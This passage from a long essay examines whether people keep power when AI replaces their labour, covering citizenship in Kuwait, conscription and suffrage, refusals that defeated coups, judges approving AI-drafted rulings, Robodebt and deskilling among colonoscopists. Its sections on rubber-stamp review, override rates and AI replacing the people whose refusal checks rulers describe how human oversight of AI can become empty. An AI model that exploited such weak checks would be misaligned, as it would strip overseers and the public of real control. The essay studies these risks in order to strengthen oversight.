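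Kuwait's new emir took office in December 2023 and dissolved parliament the following May. By April 2026, the government had revoked the citizenship of more than 71,000 people, about 4.6 percent of all Kuwaitis. In August, proposed changes to the citizenship law also expanded the grounds for revocation, according to The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026). Kuwait had plenty of oil both when rights expanded and when they shrank, so oil money alone explains neither change. The rulers' need for political support explains the expansion better than it explains the timing of the reversal, which some Kuwaitis attribute to the emir's outlook.

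The theory's statistical support is weaker than its logic. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), Clarke and Stone found that many of the original results disappeared once they controlled properly for democracy. The size of the coalition may matter less than other features of democracies, such as a free press and independent courts.

AI could shrink the winning coalition without changing who may vote. A dictator who now depends on thousands of officers might need only the few people who control the military's AI. In a democracy, the coalition stays large as long as elections actually decide who governs and the losers leave office. People who expect votes to protect everyone therefore have a clear condition to defend, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will last.

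### Conscripts and the vote

Mass armies gave governments a reason to please ordinary men. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and found that railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, while accurate long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. Scheve and Stasavage had earlier found that countries that mobilised mass armies for the First World War raised their top tax rates much more than other countries did. They argue that governments taxed the rich to compensate for conscripting everybody else.

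Britain's 1918 reform directly linked the vote to military service. Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, let men who had served in the war vote at 19, and took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years. It also gave the vote to many women over 30, but left out most of the younger women who had worked in munitions factories. Their exclusion suggests that the vote was not simply a reward for usefulness.

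Other countries don't fit the pattern well. New Zealand's women gained the vote in 1893 without serving in an army. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Russia's tsars conscripted millions of men and gave them little say in government. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), the political scientist Adam Przeworski found that rulers extended the vote to poorer men mostly when they feared unrest, whereas women's suffrage owed more to parties' hopes of winning elections. Conscription may have helped poorer men gain the vote by training many discontented men to use weapons, which made unrest more dangerous.

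The more important question for AI is what happened once armies needed fewer people. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. It ended the draft two years later, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. High taxes on the rich did not last as well, and Scheve and Stasavage partly attribute the decline in these taxes to the end of mass warfare. Legal rights may therefore last longer than economic benefits after the need that helped create them is gone. But Americans who no longer had to fight still worked and paid taxes, so the government had lost only one of its reasons to listen to them.

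### Orders that people refused

Rulers also need people to carry out their orders, and several seizures of power failed because people refused. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants ignored him, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the city. His government collapsed within days. When French generals seized Algiers in April 1961, many conscripts heard President de Gaulle on their transistor radios telling them to disobey, and the revolt soon fell apart. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, where opponents of a Soviet coup had gathered.

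Refusal can also help the wrong side. In 1920, senior German officers would not order their troops to fire on the troops backing Kapp's coup against the elected government. A single refusal may also achieve nothing if the government can find somebody else to carry out the order. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and his army went in under another commander.

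Chenoweth and Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent ones succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. One reason they give is that large peaceful crowds are more likely to win over soldiers and officials, some of whom have friends or relatives among the protesters. But a campaign's success may also be partly a cause of desertions, because soldiers are more likely to desert a government that already seems to be losing.

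This historical comparison gives the most reason to worry about AI, because machines could replace the people whose refusal stopped these coups. Developers could build AI that refuses unlawful orders more reliably than soldiers have, but the governments and companies that these refusals are supposed to restrain would decide whether to build it that way.

### Pensioners and disabled people

Most pensioners no longer work, but rich democracies spend heavily on them. Since 2011, Britain has normally raised its state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, price inflation or 2.5 percent. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell argues that America's public pension helped to create its own defenders. It gave older people money and free time for politics and a benefit to protect, and they became unusually active voters.

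Disabled Americans won legal protection with much less economic leverage. In 1977, activists occupied a federal building in San Francisco for nearly a month, until the government signed rules against discrimination in programmes it funded. The Americans with Disabilities Act followed in 1990. Many disabled people work, but the law also protects those who cannot. Campaigners relied on votes, public sympathy and allies rather than the threat of a strike.

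These rights have failed where people lost political influence. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many of them disabled people in institutions. In Nazi Germany, propaganda presented disabled people as a financial burden, and the state began murdering patients in 1939. Public protest, including a bishop's sermons, helped persuade Hitler to halt the main gassing programme in August 1941, after it had killed about 70,000 people, but the state continued the murders by other methods.

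Pensioners are an encouraging precedent for a world in which AI does the work, because they show that voters will support people who produce nothing. But workers pay for pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas the owners of an AI economy would never expect to live on a state payment. Still, if nearly everyone lived on such payments, an overwhelming majority of voters would defend them. The comparison works as long as those voters can still remove a government that cuts the payments.

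### What would change the assessment

In none of these cases could rulers do without a whole population as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials at the same time. Pensioners and many Gulf citizens do well without being economically useful, which rules out the simplest version of the premise. But in nearly every case where people kept their rights, they could still vote a government out, make trouble for it, or rely on others who could.

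The Gulf states may soon provide a better test. Several want to depend less on oil, but the Migration Policy Institute reports that taxing citizens might harm their allegiance, so governments are courting wealthy foreigners and investors instead. The case that rulers serve people because they need them would be stronger if states that started taxing their citizens gave them more say while similar states without new taxes did not, and weaker if political rights grew just as fast without new taxes.

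In established democracies, researchers could study how governments treat people as tax revenue shifts from wages to the profits of AI companies. The premise that rulers serve people only because they need them would look considerably weaker if governments kept accepting election defeats, obeying courts and paying to educate children whose work nobody expected to need. It would look stronger if spending on people fell first where their taxes mattered least, especially if voters objected and could not reverse the cuts. If elections became less fair before a government's need for its people declined, as they did in Guyana before the oil money arrived, the cause would probably be something else.

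## Does a judge or official who signs off still decide?

The civil servants who ignored Kapp in Berlin could stop his coup because he needed them to carry out his orders. An official who has to approve whatever an AI system prepares can also refuse, at least on paper. Requiring this approval is a common answer to the worry that machines will take over decisions in courts and government offices. Whether it leaves people in charge depends on what the official can find out about a case and how much trouble it is to refuse.

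### How a decision leaves the judge's hands

An AI system can settle most of a case before the judge reads anything. In the case of the farmer who missed a loan payment, it might first reduce a 300-page file to two pages. If the summary omits the vet's letter about sick cows, the farmer seems to have managed the herd badly, and the judge has no reason to look for the letter. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses an AI tool to turn court filings into a timeline before a hearing, a job that would have taken his clerks up to an hour (Wu, 2026, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*). Clerks leave things out too, but a judge can ask a clerk whether anything in the file seemed odd.

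The system might then draft the reasons. Judges who write their own opinions sometimes find halfway through that the argument doesn't work, and change the result. A judge who edits a polished draft is probably less likely to notice a flawed argument. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists experiments in which professional judges showed anchoring, meaning their answers shifted towards a number they had just seen. A system's recommendation of a four-year sentence could also shift a judge's answer in this way.

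The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court can bind people only if a human judge has written the reasons and can defend them, according to Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). Requiring the judge to write the reasons seems too strict, since many judges sign opinions that their clerks drafted. The requirement that the judge can defend them is more useful, because a judge who could not explain the result to the losing side without the draft has probably not decided the case.

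The recommendation becomes the default, and disagreeing with it takes longer than approving it. Suppose a benefits officer has to review 60 recommendations in an eight-hour day. Approving one takes two minutes, while rejecting one takes 40, because the officer has to find the evidence and write reasons. Approving all 60 takes two hours. Rejecting ten and approving the rest takes 500 minutes, which is longer than the working day. The officer can therefore reject at most nine, even if more are wrong.

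Real reviewers can be even more rushed. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend an average of four minutes checking each request for a default judgment, a ruling for the claimant because the defendant never replied. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied requests from companies that buy old debts. The average file had about 55 pages, and the attorneys had to verify more than a dozen legal requirements. Only 6 percent of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond, so there is usually nobody else to spot a mistake. Of 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the company, 4 percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10 percent had an amount that was too high, and 32 percent had errors that the company should have had to correct first. No AI had recommended anything in these cases, so lack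 of time was enough to make the human check weak.

Worledge and colleagues also found that AI could improve the check. They built an assistant that gives a recommendation on each requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the file. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6 percent more accurate and about 26 percent faster on the average requirement, though the students had more time than court staff do. The highlighted passages may matter because, in earlier research, people accepted more wrong advice when a system only gave an explanation and less when they could check the evidence. But a court that saves a quarter of its attorneys' time could give each of them a third more cases, and the reviewers would be as rushed as before.

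### A war criminal and a car crash

The law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran have twice given AI models a test that US federal judges had already taken. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o decided an appeal based on a real case from the Yugoslav wars. A general had supplied an army that committed war crimes, and the question on appeal was whether he was guilty even if he had not directed his help specifically towards the crimes.

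In Spamann and Klöhn's original test, each of the 31 judges received a precedent that favoured either conviction or acquittal. The test also varied the defendant's attitude: he either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation or showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. His attitude was legally irrelevant, but the judges were more likely to rule for the remorseful man, and on average they gave the precedent little weight. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the remorse, much as law students had done.

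American judges rarely hear war crimes appeals, so the second experiment used a car crash. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 federal judges. A woman was badly hurt while a friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The only question was which state's law applied.

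The case came in eight versions. The crash happened in one of the two states while both friends lived in the other, either the woman or the driver was the more sympathetic character, and the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming courts follow a rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard that applies the law of the state most closely connected with the accident and the people involved, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both friends lived.

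GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs. The judges, who had 50 minutes each, reached it 52 percent of the time. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 showed a statistically significant preference for the sympathetic party.

The judges followed the law only slightly more often than chance would predict, but their decisions were not simply random. They applied the Kansas cap on damages in 31 percent of cases, though the law called for it in 46 percent. They departed from the law most often in South Dakota when the standard pointed to Kansas, and so to the lower award. In those cases, 18 percent followed the standard if the injured woman was sympathetic and 33 percent if the driver was. When the standard pointed to Nebraska and full compensation, the figures were 54 and 75 percent. Only about eight judges received each version, so the individual figures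 are rough, but the pattern suggests that many judges were reluctant to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her damages.

Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. The standard lists several factors, including where the injury happened and where the parties' relationship was centred. One judge chose Kansas law, which meant the lower award, because the car rental, the crash and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas. That looks more like discretion than error. Other judges made mistakes, most often about where the woman lived. The experiment therefore overstates how badly the judges did, though it doesn't show by how much.

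In 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap that some of the judges had disliked, ruling that it infringed the right to a jury trial. Courts in several other states have struck down similar caps. A judge who had bent the law to avoid the cap in 2018 would have been wrong by the test's standard, even though the law was moving toward that result.

The legal question was also narrow. Another judge had already established the facts, so nobody had to decide whether a witness was lying, and the lawyers' briefs set out the arguments on each side. Unlike in a real case, the judges had no clerks or colleagues to consult. The result is good evidence that a current model can apply a known doctrine to settled facts more reliably than a hurried judge, but much weaker evidence about trials.

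Some of the older models did no better than the judges. One of them, GPT-4.1, scored 50 percent because it always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule. It apparently applied the law of the friends' home state regardless of the forum's doctrine. If Wyoming's courts had all relied on it, they would have decided every case of this kind wrongly, whereas the judges' many mistakes were not all the same.

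The 61 judges wrote their own reasons, so they could avoid the cap without saying so, and most of their opinions did not mention its effect on the injured woman. If they had been reviewing drafts by GPT-5 that correctly applied the law, then to avoid the cap they would have had to reject sound reasoning and explain why. Some would have admitted that they thought the cap unjust, which would at least be honest, but others would probably have signed the draft.

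In an April 2026 lecture, Posner predicted that judges would increasingly rely on AI behind the scenes without always acknowledging it, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He wanted people to keep deciding close cases, saying, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The best evidence on how an AI assistant affects working judges comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report a randomised trial with 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes before it answers.

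A group of 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 received only the general course. The JudgeGPT course greatly increased use of the chatbot. Judges who took it logged in about 56 times and sent about 212 prompts, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts for those who received the chatbot with the general course.

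The court records covered whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had received the chatbot and its course in the first wave. A district at the median, where the share was about 20 percent, resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than a district with no such judges, or 6.3 percent more than average. The rate of appeals fell very slightly.

That gain looks surprisingly large. If it came entirely from the fifth of judges with JudgeGPT, each of them would have had to resolve roughly 30 percent more cases using a chatbot they opened once or twice a week. The records also cover only one year after the training began. A gain is plausible, but the true effect may well be smaller.

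The evidence on quality is also provisional. Appeals in Pakistan take years, so nobody yet knows whether higher courts will reverse more of these judgments. An AI model compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. It rated the later one better 59 percent of the time for judges who received JudgeGPT and its course, and 42 percent of the time for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample, and their ratings matched the model's about as often as they matched each other's.

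The chat records are the trial's best evidence of who decides. In nearly 60 percent of prompts, judges asked for information, such as what a legal term meant. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently made the decision and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge asked JudgeGPT to assess the right outcome, supply the reasoning or write an order without much guidance. At 212 prompts per trained judge, that would be about 40 such requests each. Some judges may have wanted a second opinion and then ignored it, but the prompts don't show how many did.

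The course seemed to encourage judges to decide first and then ask for help with the text. The judges had also volunteered, and their instructors had told them that JudgeGPT could invent citations. If a court installed a similar tool to clear a backlog and didn't train its judges, they might use it less and form worse habits.

### Do reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. Two federal judges in the United States, one in Mississippi and one in New Jersey, had to withdraw rulings that contained made-up quotes and allegations. The litigants noticed the errors, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. Such cases show that automation bias can occur in court, but finding out how common it is requires experiments.

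Agudo, Liberal and colleagues ran two experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). Volunteers judged whether a series of defendants were guilty, with support from what they believed was an AI system, and some of the support was deliberately wrong. Wrong support made the volunteers less accurate, particularly if they saw it before forming their own view. Courts could therefore ask judges to write down a provisional answer before opening the AI's draft, although this would use up some of the time the draft was meant to save.

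The volunteers were not judges, and trained officials may be harder to mislead. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found that they were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. This may be partly because of a recent scandal in the Netherlands, in which the tax authority, partly guided by an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. Officials may also defer too much to both algorithms and experts.

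Judges can also ignore a machine. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly provided or withheld a risk score when a judge was deciding whether to require cash bail. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. But the score came from a short checklist, which an experienced judge could disregard more easily than a fluent draft that cites the right statutes. The most useful test would give sitting judges drafts from a 2026 model, with a few planted errors, and only as much time as they normally have to review them.

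### Why override rates do not measure control

If a ministry's officials reject 10 percent of the AI's recommendations, that rate alone is very little evidence that people are still in charge. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 50 are wrong. An official who rejects 100 of them at random will correct about 5 mistakes and reverse about 95 right answers, leaving about 140 errors instead of 50. The table compares this official with three others.

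| Reviewer | Rejections | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Rejects at random | 100 | 5 | 95 | 140 |
| Checks quickly | 100 | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Checks carefully | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |

The random official and the quick checker override decisions at the same rate, though only the quick checker understands the cases. The careful checker does the most good, with half as many rejections as either of them. The quick checker finds nine in ten mistakes but still leaves more errors than someone who signs everything.

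The reason is that right answers are so much more common than wrong ones. If c is the share of mistakes that a reviewer catches and f is the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly rejects, review reduces errors only when

50c > 950f, or c > 19f

If a system gets 5 percent of cases wrong, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of its mistakes must wrongly reject fewer than 4.7 percent of its right answers to correct more errors than they introduce. If a better system got only 0.5 percent of cases wrong, that limit would fall to about 0.45 percent. As systems improve, it becomes easier to argue that human reviewers do more harm than good, even if they are as skilled as ever.

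An official who never overrides the machine's recommendations may have read every file and agreed, or may have read none. An agency could find out by adding old cases with deliberately wrong recommendations to the official's work and counting how many the official catches. Correcting the wrong answers before they reached anyone would keep the test harmless. But an official can catch every planted mistake and still have little control if a superior routinely restores the machine's recommendation.

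### Courts that already use AI

Brazil has one of the world's highest rates of litigation, and its courts are building their own generative AI to cope. In *JudgeGPT* (unrelated to the Pakistani chatbot), Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe how central leadership and digital records made this possible. Brazil's rules forbid some uses, such as predicting from someone's personality whether they will reoffend, and require safeguards for others. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who helped write the rules on generative AI, so she knows the system well but has a stake in it.

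Chinese courts have gone further in using AI to standardise judgments. A national system finds earlier cases of the same type, analyses them and drafts a judgment, and some regions offer what Ferrari and colleagues call "robojudges". Courts in Jiangsu province have also tried software that warns when a judge's draft departs from the outcomes of similar cases. Judges can still disagree with a warning, but they may try to avoid getting many warnings if their careers depend on superiors who can see them. Similar cases would then get similar results, which litigants may well want, but a judge who noticed that a case was unusual would take a risk by saying so.

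Abu Dhabi has been more explicit about giving AI a part in the ruling itself. In July 2026 Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, who heads its judicial department, announced what he called the world's first judicial AI platform (Emarat Al Youm, *منصور بن زايد*, 2026). The official news agency said the platform would be rolled out over 18 months with full human oversight (Erin, *В ОАЭ запустят первый в мире судебный ИИ*, 2026). The first phase began in September. For certain kinds of case, a "judicial assistant" now recommends decisions to prosecutors and criminal courts and drafts rulings with citations (Aletihad, *قضاء أبوظبي" تبدأ التشغيل الفعلي للمرحلة الأولى من منصة الذكاء الاصطناعي القضائية*, 2026). The recommendations do not bind the judge, who makes the final decision.

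Abu Dhabi's judges formally retain all their authority. But the same assistant can advise the prosecutor and draft the judge's ruling, so both may contain a mistake that a human judge working separately might have caught. Whether judges use their freedom to disagree with the assistant will depend on their caseloads and on how the department treats those who often do. Figures on how often judges catch errors deliberately planted in drafts, and records of how long they spend on each draft, would help outsiders assess this.

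Other work may need no judge. In June the department reviewed plans for software that would process enforcement requests automatically and lift restrictions on debtors once they had paid, according to Emirates 24|7's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department reviews AI initiatives to advance judicial, notary services* (2026). Few debtors would want to wait for a person to confirm a payment, but they would have more reason to want a person involved in a refusal.

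American judges use AI more cautiously, or at least report doing so. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60 percent of those who replied had used AI in their work at least once, and 22.4 percent used it weekly or daily (Bloomberg Government, *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, 2026). Thirty percent had used it for legal research and 15.5 percent for reviewing documents, but only 1.8 percent for drafting orders or opinions (LawNext, *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work*, 2026). These judges rarely use AI to write their rulings, but some let it influence what they read. Since nearly four in five of the sample did not reply, heavy users may be under-represented.

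A litigant in Nevada claimed that a state judge had let AI decide his case. He sued her, arguing that a ruling made without any human thought could not be a judicial act, so she should lose the immunity that protects judges from lawsuits. In August 2026 a federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed the case, *Phillips v. Parlade*. The court did not decide whether the state judge had relied entirely on AI. As the law professor Eugene Volokh explained in *Reason*, she would be immune even if she had.

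To decide whether an act is judicial, the court asked whether it was a normal function of a judge, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether it concerned a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. The test doesn't cover who worked out the decision, and with good reason. Judges could hardly work if every losing party could sue them and demand to know how they had reached their decisions. The litigant could still appeal, or complain to the body that disciplines judges. But the ruling illustrates that someone can have formal authority over a decision without any real influence on it. If the allegation were true, the judge would have contributed only her name, and the decision would still count as hers for the purposes of immunity.

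### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used only data-matching and simple arithmetic, not AI in the modern sense. It is still among the clearest cases of what can happen when a government automates decisions about millions of payments and makes it hard to object.

People on Australian benefits reported their earnings every two weeks, and their benefit fell as they earned more. The government also had each person's annual income from the tax office. Before 2016, when the two didn't match, an official usually investigated, sometimes by asking an employer for payslips. From 2016, people instead had to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't provide enough evidence, the system could calculate a debt as if they had earned their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights.

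Few people on benefits earn the same amount all year. A student might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income for the other half. Averaging those earnings over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $300, the system calculates that the government overpaid the student by $350 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. The student gets a bill for $4,550 despite owing nothing, and to disprove the debt has to find payslips that may be several years old.

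The department soon went from investigating about 20,000 discrepancies a year to sending up to 20,000 letters a week. Officials still worked there, but in many cases nobody had looked for the evidence the law required of what a person had earned in each fortnight.

Several people noticed the problem. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 nevertheless stated that no new legislation was needed. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers early in 2017 that the system was producing false debts, but they did not act.

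The appeals tribunal had more authority than Taylor, and from March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Other members reached similar conclusions. But each ruling cancelled or sent back only the debt in question. The government did not appeal to the tribunal's higher division, where a decision would have been public and much harder to ignore. It accepted each ruling and kept sending letters to everyone else. Carney was not reappointed when his term ended later that year.

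A court case that the government could not avoid finally stopped the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, first sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, but the department dropped her debt before a judge could rule. The lawyers then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized. In September 2019, while that case was pending, the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. In November the department stopped raising debts that way, and the government conceded in the Federal Court that Amato's debt was invalid.

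By then Robodebt had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people and had collected about A$750 million of it. The government agreed to refunds in 2020 and later to compensation. In its July 2023 report, a royal commission called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from the families of young men who died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

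A better system would probably not have made the arithmetical mistake, which was the easiest part to correct. A modern language model could read payslips, and one that reliably followed the law might have refused to average incomes at all. But people inside the government had understood the problem before the first letter went out, and the scheme still lasted more than three years after its launch because nobody who understood it had the power to stop it. Officials who sign off an AI's decisions could be in Taylor's position, able to see that something is wrong but unable to do more than report it.

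People outside the department stopped the scheme. Legal aid lawyers had time to prepare a test case, and a court could rule publicly on the scheme's legal basis. If the department, the tribunal and the court had all relied on the same AI, the outcome would have depended on a single reading of the law.

### Mercy under perfect enforcement

A superintelligence could enforce real rules every time, unlike Robodebt, which enforced a rule that did not exist. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents with superhuman abilities to gather information and enforce the law, and thinks this could both strengthen and undermine legal institutions. Kolt also warns that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle.

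Perfect enforcement would help workers whose employers cheat them of wages and often get away with it because inspectors are scarce. It would also help the people cheated by rich tax evaders, who can outlast an underfunded tax office, and it would remove the suspicion that officials let their friends off.

Legislatures wrote most laws expecting that offenders would usually not be caught. Suppose the fine for speeding is $500 and the police catch one offence in 50. Each offence then costs the driver $10 on average. If cameras and AI catch every offence, a driver who drifts over the limit three times a month owes $18,000 a year. To keep the average cost the same, the legislature would have to cut the fine to $10 and adjust thousands of other penalties in the same way.

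Uneven enforcement has also helped to change bad laws. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries that did not want to hang a thief would value the goods at 39. The jurist William Blackstone called this "pious perjury". Reformers cited these verdicts as evidence that the law was too harsh, and by the end of the 1830s Parliament had abolished hanging for most thefts. An accurate machine would have recorded the true value of the goods, and reformers would not have had these verdicts to cite.

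Those juries were more lenient with some defendants than with others. A servant whose respectable employer spoke for her had a better chance than a stranger. People who defend discretion have to defend some of this unfairness too, or explain how officials could keep the power to be lenient without using it unfairly.

An AI could be lenient too. Its developers could tell it to waive a penalty in cases of real hardship, and a superintelligent system might recognise hardship that no legislature had foreseen and that a tired official would miss. It would also treat like cases alike. But when one jury spares a thief, the law stays the same and the next jury can decide differently. If a single system spares every thief in the same position, it has changed the law for the whole country. If its instructions forbid that, it will spare none of them.

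## Do people keep the skill to judge for themselves?

Judges and officials can correct an AI system's mistakes only if they know how to decide a case without it. When they are busy, automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment) may keep them from using that knowledge. After years of relying on AI, they may lose the knowledge itself, and then nobody could take over if the system failed or the public wanted to switch it off.

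### Losing a skill, never learning it and not using it

Suppose a tax office has relied on AI for 15 years when the system starts making serious mistakes. Some officials stopped assessing returns long ago but still know how, and they could start again the next day if somebody noticed the mistakes. Others have lost the skill (deskilling in the strict sense) and would need a refresher course. The youngest never acquired it and would need full training from people who can still do the job.

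In the long run the youngest officials matter most, because a profession can lose a skill even if none of its members forgets anything. In a profession of 30,000 people with 30-year careers, 1,000 people join and 1,000 retire each year. If beginners stop learning to work unaided in the year AI arrives, 20,000 people can still do so after ten years, 5,000 after 25 years and nobody after 30. Researchers who tested only the older members during that time would find no loss of skill.

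Recovery also gets harder the longer people wait. After 25 years, each remaining expert would have five colleagues to teach, and after 29 years each would have 29. Somebody would still have to do the work during the teaching.

Some skills may be worth losing. A dairy farmer with a milking robot may manage well without the old milking skills, at least until the robot breaks down.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

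The best evidence from working professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that in 44 randomised trials, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7 percent of patients when they used AI and in 36.7 percent when they did not.

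Zhou was reviewing the study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) that started the debate about deskilling. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4 percent of these patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent after. Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that the doctors had come to rely on the AI too much.

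Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few colonoscopies in the last phase, this rate was almost the same in the first and last phases. The six experienced doctors' detection rate hardly changed.

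| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, about a third with AI |
| What counted as success | Finding at least one adenoma or cancer | Finding at least one polyp that the doctor judged to be 5 mm or larger |
| When doctors worked without AI | Before it arrived, and while they were using it on other patients | Before it arrived, and after it had gone |
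| Change without AI, experienced doctors | 28.4 to 22.4 percent | 28.3 to 27.2 percent |
| Main weakness | Patients may have differed between the two periods | Doctors may have improved with time anyway |

The share of women among the Polish patients fell from 62 to 55 percent, which should have raised the detection rate because men are more likely to have adenomas. Other differences may have lowered it. Zhou points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which could strongly affect what they found. It is also unclear whether the patients who went without AI after it arrived were chosen at random.

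Another objection is that two related measures did not fall significantly, which Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about a fifth, similar to the drop in the detection rate, but the figure was too variable to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. If the doctors did get worse, they may have been missing mainly small growths. Pedersen and colleagues counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so they could have overlooked such a loss.

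The fixed order of the Norwegian phases is a bigger problem for the beginners than for the experienced doctors. On average, the beginners' colonoscopies without AI in the last phase came 17 months later than those in the first. In that time, ordinary practice might have improved their skills by as much as AI had eroded them. Three of the seven beginners also did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

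The Norwegian trial makes a large lasting loss unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one. By a standard calculation that ignores differences between doctors, it had about a 90 percent chance of detecting a six-point fall among the experienced doctors, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point fall. Its margin of error includes falls of up to about five points. The Polish study's margin of error runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so if the two outcome measures are roughly comparable, a fall of two to five points would fit both studies.

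Both results could also be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between assisted and unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment, doctors' eyes travelled less across the image when AI was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something. Such a habit could explain the loss, and it might form and fade quickly.

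If so, doctors could take back the work after a failure, but they would be at their worst in the first weeks, when patients would have no AI to help. This is still a guess. Critics of the study by Budzyń and colleagues include van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses and that the question now needs proper trials. Sánchez (2026) also classes their result as an early signal in an October review, *Augmentation or erosion?*

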